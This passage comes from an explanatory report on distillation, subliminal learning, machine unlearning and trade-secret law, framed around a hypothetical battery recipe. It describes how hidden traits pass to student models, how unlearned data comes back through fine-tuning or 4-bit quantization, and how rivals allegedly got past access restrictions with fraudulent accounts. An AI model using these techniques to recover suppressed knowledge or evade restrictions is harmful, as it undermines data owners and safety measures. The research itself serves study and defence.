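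Later work found that the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reproduced it to a meaningful degree in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on the adapter's size and vanishes when developers train all the weights instead. The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the top of the conversation. One student model said "wolf" in 50.4 percent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones in training and in 12.9 percent when the researchers left them out, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model.

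The newest experiments contradict part of that account. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also obtained it between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students trained on number lists favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the typical increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. On-policy distillation was more dependable, passing on the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

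In some models, much of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

Two other studies used traits that are closer to working knowledge than a liking for cats. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a teacher model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for the sake of a business goal. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions, trained student models on only the correct answers, and then gave the students management dilemmas. A student based on IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 51.5 percent of cases after learning from the more cautious teacher, and in 28.1 percent after learning from the other. The difference remained when another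 model rewrote the answers. The effect was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models.

The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2 percent of positions in the answers. Excluding those positions from training closed 59 percent of the gap between the Granite students, but only 29 percent of the gap between students based on a Qwen model. A reviewer would have been unlikely to spot such words, since many were as ordinary as "how" and "rather".

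In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on school mathematics problems, had it produce only number lists, and trained students on those lists. The students' scores on mathematics tests rose with the number of lists, while the scores of control students changed less. This suggests that a student can gain some of a teacher's skill from material that never shows the skill in use, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears because number lists have some connection to mathematics.

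The same study shows how imprecise these signals are. With only 1,000 number lists, students of a tiger-loving teacher tended to prefer lions. At that scale, the intended animal stood out from every alternative in 2 of 16 cases, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 lists. A check on a small sample of a teacher's output could therefore miss what a student would learn from all of it. Still, the researchers were choosing among a short list of animals, and no teacher in these experiments passed on anything as detailed as a recipe.

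### Exam answers that reach a student

In one experiment, isolated items did pass from teacher to student. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) used GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. It trained a teacher on the test's correct answers, then distilled the teacher into a student using a separate collection of medical exam questions. The student, a very small model, never trained on a GPQA question. Without the teacher it scored 25.76 percent, no better than guessing. After distillation it scored 73.94 percent, close to the 77.3 percent of OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time.

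The slight overlap in subject between the medical questions and the test doesn't account for the result. The student scored 69.16 percent when the researchers used English reading-comprehension questions instead. It scored 56.57 percent when they replaced the medical answer choices with random characters, and 50 percent when every choice was the same string of the letter "a".

Repeating the distillation removed little of the knowledge when students learned only from the teacher's scores. Over five rounds, in which each student became the next one's teacher, accuracy fell from 74.75 to 72.22 percent. When students also learned the correct answers to the medical questions, it fell from 70.71 to 54.04 percent. A company therefore can't assume that distilling through several models will remove the restricted data's knowledge from the last one.

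A recipe may well be harder to pass on. The answers to 198 four-way questions amount to at most 396 bits, or about 50 bytes, while the 200-word recipe takes about a kilobyte. The student received the teacher's numerical scores, which carry more information than a written answer. It also had the same design as its teacher, and its score fell to 59.39 percent when the teacher was a larger model. The student only had to choose from the options given, and Mansurov and colleagues did not test whether it could write out anything the teacher had memorized.

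The result suggests that the battery maker could test a student by asking it to pick the right additive from a list of twelve. A student that can't recite the recipe might still pick correctly more often than a similar student whose teacher had not trained on the reports. As with any short answer, the examiner would need to test both students.

### The recipe and the charging rule

The teacher would almost certainly have to write out the recipe for the contractor's student to learn all of it. Suppose that 1,000 of the contractor's 100,000 questions are about additives, and that the teacher recites the recipe in one out of every 1,000 answers to such questions. The chance that the recipe appears at least once in the student's training data is then 63 percent. Even if it does appear, it is probably in only one of the 100,000 answers, and models seldom memorize a text they see once. The student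 therefore usually retains less of the recipe than the teacher. The recipe's quantities are also hard to predict, unlike the repetitive texts that students memorized most easily.

The contractor's choices affect how likely this outcome is. Using the openings of the reports as questions would prompt the teacher to complete them, as Borkar and colleagues' hard distillation did. Training the student on the answers many times would give it more chances to memorize the recipe. Searching the answers for the recipe and deleting any matches would remove the most direct way for it to reach the student. The contractor has to search before returning the reports, because afterwards only the battery maker knows what to search for.

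The charging rule is different because people use distillation to pass on this kind of knowledge, and a contractor whose student hadn't learned the rule would conclude that the distillation had failed. If 5,000 of the questions are about charging, the rule shapes most of the 5,000 answers, each time in different words. The student only needs to learn what those answers have in common, which it can do without memorizing any of them and with far fewer weights than the teacher has.

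Deleting every answer that states the rule might not keep it out of the student, since answers about heat, ageing and warranty claims could still reflect it. The contractor would have to remove the rule from the teacher first, or leave out so many questions that the student would know little about batteries.

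## Can restricted data be removed from a trained model?

If the battery maker asks the contractor to delete the recipe, the contractor can't find and erase it like a database record, because training on the recipe changed weights that the model also uses for chemistry, grammar and the other 19,999 reports. Researchers have developed unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. These methods can usually stop a model from producing the data in ordinary use, but more thorough tests often show that the data is still there.

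### What complete removal means

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset D and now has to make the model unlearn F, a part of D. Unlearning succeeds completely if nobody can tell the result from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Two training runs on identical data give different weights because the program shuffles the examples at random, so the unlearned model only has to be one that retraining could plausibly have produced.

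Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal for single facts in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* If the recipe had called for 3 percent of the additive instead of 2 percent, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess, so it suits the recipe but not the charging rule.

Exact methods guarantee complete removal because they redo the training without the restricted data. Retraining a large model from scratch is often too expensive, so in 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts called shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers by vote. If the contractor had put the battery reports into 20 shards of 1,000, the recipe could have affected only one model, and retraining it would cost about a twentieth as much as retraining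 all 20. The charging rule, however, would probably be in all 20 models. The developer also has to split the data before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that such a method can't be applied afterwards to a model like Llama 3 405B, which Meta did not train that way.

The contractor has an easier case than most developers because the reports entered its model only during fine-tuning. If it kept the pre-trained weights, it could fine-tune them again on the other 19,999 reports and then distill a new student. But it has already returned the reports. Unless it borrows them again, it can only go back to the pre-trained weights, which removes the recipe along with everything else the model learned from the battery maker.

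### Running training backwards

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, which takes much less computation. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the training rule. In the two-weight battery model, training on the first report, about a cell that lasted 900 cycles, raised a from 0 to 8, b from 500 to 508 and the prediction from 500 to 516.

To unlearn that report, the program calculates the slopes again at the new weights. Both are 2 × (516 − 900) = −768. Gradient ascent adds 0.01 times the slope to each weight instead of subtracting it. This lowers a to 0.32 and b to 500.32, which are close to their starting values but not equal to them. A second step would lower the prediction to about 485, which is further from 900 than it was before the model saw the report. The rule has no stopping condition. A real model would also have trained on thousands of other reports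 in the meantime, so reversing one step would not restore any earlier state.

A language model's error on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The error is about 0.1 when p is 90 percent and 4.6 when p is 1 percent, and it has no upper limit. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase this error on the material it should forget, can ruin the model when used alone. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained this way scored zero on both the material it was supposed to forget and the material it was supposed to keep.

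Developers therefore add a second collection of texts that the model should still handle well. In a method called gradient difference, the program minimizes −L_forget + α × L_retain, where L_forget and L_retain are the average errors on the first and second collections and α sets how much the second one counts. Each update makes the recipe less probable while limiting the damage to other battery knowledge. The developer tries several settings and picks one that suppresses the recipe without losing too much accuracy on other material. In their main results, Deeb and Roger accepted a loss of up to 5 percent of that accuracy.

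Another method, representation misdirection, changes the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an output. It trains the model to shift these numbers in a random direction for texts on the unwanted subject and to keep them roughly as they were before training for other texts.

### Tests that bring the data back

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts were gone or only hidden. They took facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pre-training, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. Knowing when one event happened is little help in dating another, so the fine-tuning would have taught the model little about the remaining answers. Yet the model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the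 same fine-tuning. The result held for gradient difference, representation misdirection and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. Some of that accuracy came from guessing, because the questions were multiple-choice, but most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

Unlearning worked better on facts learned in fine-tuning, which is how the contractor's model learned the recipe. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, the same attack recovered less than 35 percent of the original accuracy, but the third, representation misdirection, still failed. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31.2 percent after the same training, so the two successful methods had left little for the attack to recover.

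Fine-tuned facts can survive unlearning too. In a harder experiment, Deeb and Roger stored the birth years in the first half of the model's layers and ran unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, but fine-tuning on other birth years brought it back to 83 percent. They warn that if this attack recovers nothing, that does not prove the facts were removed, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different place. The attack also needs unrelated facts that the developer has unlearned in the same way, so an examiner could not use it on a single recipe.

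Zhang, Wang and colleagues recovered forgotten text without further training by rounding the models' weights. Companies routinely use this step, called quantization, to run models on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits per weight. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the *Harry Potter* novels, used a variant of gradient ascent to unlearn them, and measured how closely the model's continuations matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

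| Model | Full precision | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model showed slightly fewer signs of the novels than a model whose fine-tuning had never included them. An examiner who tested only the full-precision version would have concluded that the novels had been removed.

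Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the weights very little. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 possible values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, those values are 25 apart, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 6 to 8. Both round to 0, so the change disappears, while most of what the model knew before unlearning survives the rounding. At 8 bits the values are only about 1.6 apart, so 6 and 8 round to different numbers, which is why rounding to 8 bits made little difference in the experiments.

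Gradient difference did better at removing the novels' wording, for which the score rose only to 17.9 after the model was rounded to 4 bits. But the same rounding raised the model's score on questions about the books from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the original model's 36.8 after rounding. A search for copied text would have missed most of this recovered knowledge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried making larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. For the method in the table, this kept the score at about 16 after rounding. With gradient difference, it also kept the wording from returning, but the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

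### Distilling an unlearned model

A model can behave as if it has forgotten something and still retain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model.

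A third model started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggests that developers can make unlearning last by unlearning the data in one model and then distilling that model into a student with new random weights. The student copies the unlearned model's behavior but doesn't start with its hidden knowledge. This fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which traits passed most reliably between models that had the same starting weights.

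The procedure slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried, both for Korean and for multiplication and division. In some cases the student relearned nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on the unwanted material. The procedure helped less when the unlearning itself had worked poorly. After representation misdirection, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3 percent for the best method, and its student relearned more easily.

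Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set each weight to (1 − α) × w + α × β × n, where w is the old weight, n is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. Raising α from 0 to 1 takes the model from unchanged to having none of its old weights. The strongest setting matched retraining without the data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data, instead of finding every unwanted document in it.

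The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It made knowledge about biological weapons and hacking harder to relearn, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

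The contractor has already distilled its model, but without first unlearning anything, so the student could copy whatever the teacher's answers revealed. If the contractor unlearned the restricted data first and then distilled into a student with random weights, 100,000 answers about batteries would not be enough, because the student would also have to learn English and chemistry from its teacher.

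### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims, removing the effect of certain training data from a model's weights and stopping the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving either aim does not guarantee the other.

The quantization results show that suppression can hide data without removing it. A filter on the model's outputs is an even clearer case because it doesn't change the weights. The filter also has to recognize what it blocks, so a contractor that wants to filter out the recipe must keep some record of it. Suppression is enough for some legal purposes. In 2019, the EU's highest court decided that Google had to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. But a filter would not satisfy a contract that requires the contractor to delete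 the recipe.

Removal can also leave the output unchanged. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Their example of Spider-Man shows how hard it is to decide what to remove. Deleting the official images leaves photographs of people in costumes, while deleting everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would also remove much unrelated material.

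They also note that a model might still produce a phone number after a developer has removed every copy from the training data. This is less convincing, because a number that comes up by chance is uninformative unless the user has some reason to believe it. The same is true of the recipe if no other document contains or hints at it, since removing the report takes away the model's only reliable source. The argument is much stronger for the charging rule, which the model could also learn from published research.

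### Leaving the data out from the start

A developer that has not yet trained its model can filter the training data instead of relying on unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights after removing documents that might help someone make biological weapons. They used another model to compile a list of keywords from about 24,000 relevant papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter deleted all of these documents, or 8.42 percent of the pre-training collection. A milder version passed flagged documents from the final stage of training to a second program, which judged their content and kept almost half. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

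The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text, while fine-tuning can undo most safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. However, the models were small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing.

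Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since an attacker could supply the missing documents. For restricted data it could be an advantage. The contractor could leave the battery reports out of training and, for as long as it had permission to use them, include the relevant ones in each prompt. When the permission ended, there would be nothing to remove from the weights.

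### A skill that survived filtering

A much larger model gave a less encouraging result in October 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as its earlier Kimi K3 model with much more training. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking during this training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

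Moonshot measured the effect by asking its models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

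The new training therefore added 57.2 percentage points without the cuts and 47.7 points with them, so removing the security data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The cuts look more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The remaining improvement probably came from several sources. Moonshot kept training the model to read unfamiliar code, trace errors and test fixes, and those skills are much of what it takes to exploit a flaw. The cuts also applied only to the later stages of training, so anything Kimi K3 had learned about security in pre-training was still in its weights. More programming practice may have made that knowledge easier to use. Some security material may also have got past the filter. Moonshot's figures can't separate these explanations, but under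 any of them, a capability can return from other sources after a developer removes the data that teaches it most directly.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may have come from missing data. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so if the accusation is true, Fable's answers would have contained few examples of advanced hacking for K3 to learn from. This explanation is a conjecture based on an allegation. If it is right, leaving out those examples held the skill back only until Moonshot trained the model further.

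The two filtering results differ partly because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning. Another reason may be that they tested mostly factual knowledge, while hacking is a skill that overlaps with ordinary programming. The recipe is more like the biological facts, and the charging rule is more like hacking. If the contractor went back to the pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them only on published battery research, the new model might still arrive at the charging rule. In that case, it would pass a source test, because the contractor used none of the battery maker's data to make it, but fail a content test that looked for the rule.

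## When does trade-secret law treat a product as derived from a secret?

Trade-secret law, unlike patent law, allows independent discovery, so a contractor that works out the charging rule on its own from published research is not liable to the battery maker. That rule does not protect a contractor that keeps the model it trained on the reports, and it may not protect anyone who uses the student model. Courts have long decided whether a machine or a chemical process derives from someone else's secret, but they have said very little about trained models.

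### Secrets and misappropriation

In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under state law, which in most states follows a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The European Union has Directive 2016/943, which its member states have written into their own law. All of these laws require that the information be secret, valuable and protected by reasonable precautions.

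Under the US statutes, misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The contractor acquired the reports properly, since the battery maker lent them. But if the contractor promised to keep them confidential and use them only to study why cells fail, training a model for sale is a use without consent. It is harder to decide which later products also count as uses.

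Reverse engineering is lawful in both the United States and Europe. A competitor may buy one of the battery maker's cells, take it apart and identify the additive, even if the work takes a year. If it takes only an afternoon, the additive may not be a trade secret, because the law doesn't protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means. Under the federal definition, the owner has to prove that the information isn't readily ascertainable. California's statute leaves this requirement out of its definition, and Toren (2026), in *Reverse Engineering, ‘Readily Ascertainable’, and the Burden of Proof*, warns lawyers not to overlook the resulting difference in who must prove what.

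### How far a product can be from the secret

The most detailed guidance is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of US case law that courts often follow but don't have to. Comment c to its section 40 defines "use" as any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure the owner or enrich the user, including "relying on the trade secret to assist or accelerate research or development". By that definition, the contractor used the reports when it trained the teacher, regardless of what the weights retained.

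Someone who changes a trade secret or adds their own improvements is still liable if the result is "substantially derived" from the secret. They are not liable if the secret contributed so little that the product can be said to come from other sources or from independent creation. The comment gives no percentage for either threshold, so a court has to judge the contribution case by case.

Whether the contractor's student model is derived from the secret depends on what the battery maker claims as its secret. If it claims only the recipe, and the teacher model's answers never included it, the recipe contributed almost nothing to the student. If it claims the whole collection of 20,000 reports, then most of the student's information about batteries beyond public chemistry came from the secret, and neither its passage through another model nor its change of form is a defence.

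The charging rule is a hard case because the battery maker may never have worked it out. The American Law Institute says an owner can gain rights by discovering a secret or by acquiring the rights of whoever discovered it, so the contractor could argue that it discovered the rule itself. The battery maker would do better to claim the collection as its secret and treat the rule as derived from it.

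A recent case gives this approach some support. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that in September a federal court in California held that a cybersecurity company's system for collecting, analysing and using a compilation of data could plausibly be a trade secret, although some of the data came from public sources. The ruling let the claim go forward but did not decide it. A broad claim also has a drawback, since the owner must define its secret precisely enough for a court to tell what the defendant took.

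The EU directive addresses the same problem through "infringing goods", which are goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing significantly benefits from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. Anyone who makes, sells, imports or stores such goods also acts unlawfully if they knew or should have known about the misuse. The directive doesn't define how much benefit is significant, and it is unclear whether a model that customers reach only over the internet counts as goods.

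A product can benefit from a secret without being derived from it. Suppose the contractor trained 16 models on public data alone, used the confidential reports to see which one predicted battery life best, and sold that model. The choice passes at most four bits of information from the reports to the product, because 2^4 = 16, and no extraction test would find them. But if the chosen model is much better than the other fifteen, its functioning has arguably benefited significantly from the reports. A US court would probably also call this a use, since the reports assisted development. The contractor could argue more convincingly in a US court, though, that the product derives from public data.

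Whether someone can extract the secret matters more for disclosure than for use. Comment c counts as disclosure any conduct that enables another person to learn the secret, including the sale of an object from which they can obtain it. A contractor that publishes the teacher's weights could therefore disclose the recipe if a buyer can extract it by prompting or fine-tuning. If extraction would take 3 × 10^21 attempts, as it would for some passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, it is hard to see how the weights enable anyone to learn the recipe.

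### Knowing what not to try

Trade-secret law also protects negative information, such as the knowledge that a process doesn't work. Some older cases put this protection in doubt by requiring owners to use their secrets in their own business, which they wouldn't do with a failed process. The Uniform Act and the American Law Institute both reject that requirement.

Most of the battery maker's reports may describe failed experiments. If 57 out of 60 candidate additives ruin the cell, a model trained on the results can direct the contractor to the other three. The contractor can then skip 57 experiments, and its finished battery contains none of the additives that failed. An examiner could search the model's answers for those 57 additives and find none, because the model has learned not to suggest them. The evidence is more likely to be in the contractor's laboratory records, which would show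 how few experiments it ran.

### A secret of no use to a newer model

In September 2026 a Texas appeals court considered whether know-how developed for one kind of neural network was of any use to a company using another kind. CreateAI had been a pioneer of self-driving trucks before it closed that business in the United States and moved towards entertainment. It accused Bot Auto, a self-driving truck company founded by its former chief executive, of taking its trade secrets.

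One of the secrets CreateAI claimed was its system for categorizing and labelling road data. Brown (2026) explains in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that CreateAI relied on convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images, and paid people to label the objects and hazards in a vast number of pictures. Bot Auto used a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which could learn much more from unlabelled data. Both companies used "red" and "green" as categories, but the court did not think this showed that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more extensive system.

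The court upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant a temporary injunction. It pointed to evidence that the labelling conventions were "of no use to Bot Auto", according to 600 Commerce, a blog on business litigation in Texas.

The court was reviewing one judge's discretion on a preliminary record, and Brown stresses that the court did not announce a rule about obsolete technology. The court also ruled as it did because CreateAI had shown investors the positions of its trucks' sensors, another claimed secret, and because it doubted that there was any harm royalties could not repair.

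The reasoning is also narrow. CreateAI claimed the conventions people used to label its data as a trade secret, and a network that needs few labels has little use for them. The battery reports, however, are data that would be useful for training almost any type of network, so the contractor could not defend itself by pointing out that its student model has a different design from the battery maker's software.

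### What the owner has to show

The best-known recent case about AI secrets ended before anyone examined a model. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over engineers who had left or planned to leave for it, some of whom had allegedly copied xAI's source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI file a new complaint, which centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave OpenAI a presentation about his work while it was recruiting him. According to xAI, his slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had worked best and the problems it had run into, and the first page was marked "confidential material".

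Lin dismissed the case for good in June. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* explains that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring. The complaint did not show how much detail Li gave or whether he displayed the slides. The label might have referred to Li's own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had known it was hearing secrets, it would only have received them passively, and Lin interpreted "acquisition" in the federal act as requiring active conduct.

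xAI also had no facts to show that OpenAI had used anything. In an earlier document, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), Lin considered another engineer, who had allegedly copied source code about a month before he started at OpenAI. She wrote that inferring use from this would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". Li never worked at OpenAI, partly because xAI had obtained a court order to keep him from starting. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that this early success made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

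xAI filed an appeal in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The dismissal says nothing about how much of a model must come from a secret. It does show that an owner needs facts about what the other company did, which are hard to get from outside. The battery maker is in a stronger position than xAI because it handed over the reports itself, under a promise, and the contractor knew exactly what they were.

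Under the rule about possession, if the contractor stores the teacher on a disk and never runs it again, it has arguably not misused the recipe since training ended, even though the weights may contain it. The contractor may still be in breach of contract, and a court can forbid a future use that seems likely.

When an owner can't see inside a product, courts accept indirect evidence. If the defendant knew the secret and its product is substantially similar, a court may infer that the defendant used the secret. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving company WeRide accused a former executive's start-up of using its code. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities the start-up demonstrated ten weeks after another WeRide employee left. The court found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction. In an earlier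 case, the evidence included a rival's design software having the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

A shared mistake would be more useful evidence against the contractor than speed. If one report contains a misprinted quantity and the student repeats it, the student probably didn't get it from published research. Speed is less convincing in AI because new abilities appear constantly, so a plaintiff would have to rule out ordinary progress.

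The owner may also ask a court to order a limited inspection. WilmerHale reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order for a forensic search of a defendant's computers, phones and cloud accounts, partly because the order did not define what information was relevant.

In a case closer to the contractor's, the property-data company HouseCanary accused Title Source of using its confidential data to build a competing model for estimating house prices. A Texas jury awarded HouseCanary $235.4 million in compensation. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), an appeals court reversed the award in 2020 because the jury had not been asked to assess the trade-secret claim separately from a fraud claim. The reversal therefore gives little guidance on when a model derives from the data used to build it.

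### How long a ban should last

A court that finds misuse can order the defendant to stop, but normally only for as long as the secret gives the defendant an unfair lead. The American Law Institute would end the ban when the defendant could have obtained the information properly, by independent discovery or reverse engineering, and would extend it only if some head start remains. The EU directive similarly requires a time-limited ban to last long enough to remove the advantage gained.

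Suppose the contractor would have needed three years of its own testing to find the charging rule. A court might forbid it to use the rule until three years after it first received the reports. If another company publishes the rule after one year, the rule is no longer secret, but the contractor already has a working product, and an honest competitor would need perhaps six months to build one from the publication. A ban ending eighteen months after the contractor received the reports would remove that lead. The contractor could still owe the battery maker the cost of the testing it avoided.

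This calculation requires an estimate of how long honest discovery would have taken. A counterfactual test on models doesn't provide that estimate, because a model trained without the reports may lack the charging rule today even if its developer might have found the rule within a month.

A court order normally covers only the secret and what substantially derives from it. This limit is hard to apply to model weights that mix information from the reports with public chemistry. The American Law Institute allows a ban on a whole product if nothing narrower would work, for example because the secret is essential to it. *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists destroying the model and unlearning as possible remedies. Destruction seems excessive for a charging rule that competitors will soon discover, but it makes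 more sense for a recipe that would otherwise stay secret for decades.

Courts face the same problem of separating the secret's contribution from everything else when they decide how much a defendant must pay. A jury ordered Ford to give up $13.2 million in profits from a vehicle part after finding that it had misused a supplier's secrets. According to Law360's *6th Circ. Weighs Ford's $13M Trade Secrets Verdict*, the appeals judges asked whether that sum wrongly included profits from features unrelated to the secrets. If only one in a thousand of the questions a general-purpose model answers is about batteries, unrelated features would account for nearly all of the profit.

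### Distilling a rival's model

The student in the battery example learned from the contractor's own teacher. In the most prominent disputes, however, a company allegedly distilled a competitor's model by sending it questions through the public interface that customers use. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* summarizes the main allegations of 2026. In February, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The practice may not be limited to Chinese companies, since Musk testified in another case that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

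The competitor's defence is that it reverse-engineered a product the developer had put on the market. It paid for access, studied how the product behaved and built its own, without ever seeing the weights or the training data. Individual answers are not secret, because the developer sends them to anyone who asks.

Developers reply that the secret is what the model learned at great expense, which they chose not to release. Their best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals case in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the court held that collecting so many by machine could still be an improper way to take the compilation behind them. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation, but as of spring 2026 it knew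 of no published decision directly on point.

The analogy to Compulife is weaker than it looks, because every quote the bot collected reproduced a piece of Compulife's database. A language model has no stored table of answers to copy, and a student trained on its outputs does not reconstruct its weights. Developers could point to subliminal learning, but that effect is much weaker when a rival starts from its own weights, as it normally does. The rival probably learns mostly what the answers themselves show.

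Terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models give developers only limited help under trade-secret law. A customer who violates them may be in breach of contract, but the federal act's list of improper means refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who promises not to build a competitor has not promised to keep the model's answers secret. The EU directive may favour developers more on this point. Its preamble treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful unless a contract says otherwise, though it allows national law to limit such contracts.

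The fraudulent accounts could matter more than the terms. Federal law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and the American Law Institute gives the example of someone who tricks an owner into revealing one. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy human customer might reach, so spreading the questions over many accounts could have hidden the size of the collection. A company that asked the same questions from one account in its own name would have a much better defence, even if its student model were identical. In both cases, the developer would have to identify a secret that the answers revealed.

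If a rival distilled the contractor's public chatbot, it would have learned the charging rule from a product on open sale, with no reason to suspect where the rule came from. The rival would not be liable for what it did before the battery maker told it about the contractor's breach. After that, it could be liable for continuing to use the rule, although a court might let it do so in return for a royalty if it had already invested heavily in its own model.

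## What do residuals clauses let people keep, and do they fit models?

The contractor's engineers also learned from the battery maker's reports. An engineer who spent months reading them may remember for years which charging pattern prolongs battery life, and she can't return that memory with the documents. Some confidentiality agreements therefore include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use what its staff remember of confidential information. If weights are a kind of memory, the contractor might argue that such a clause also lets it keep what its model learned.

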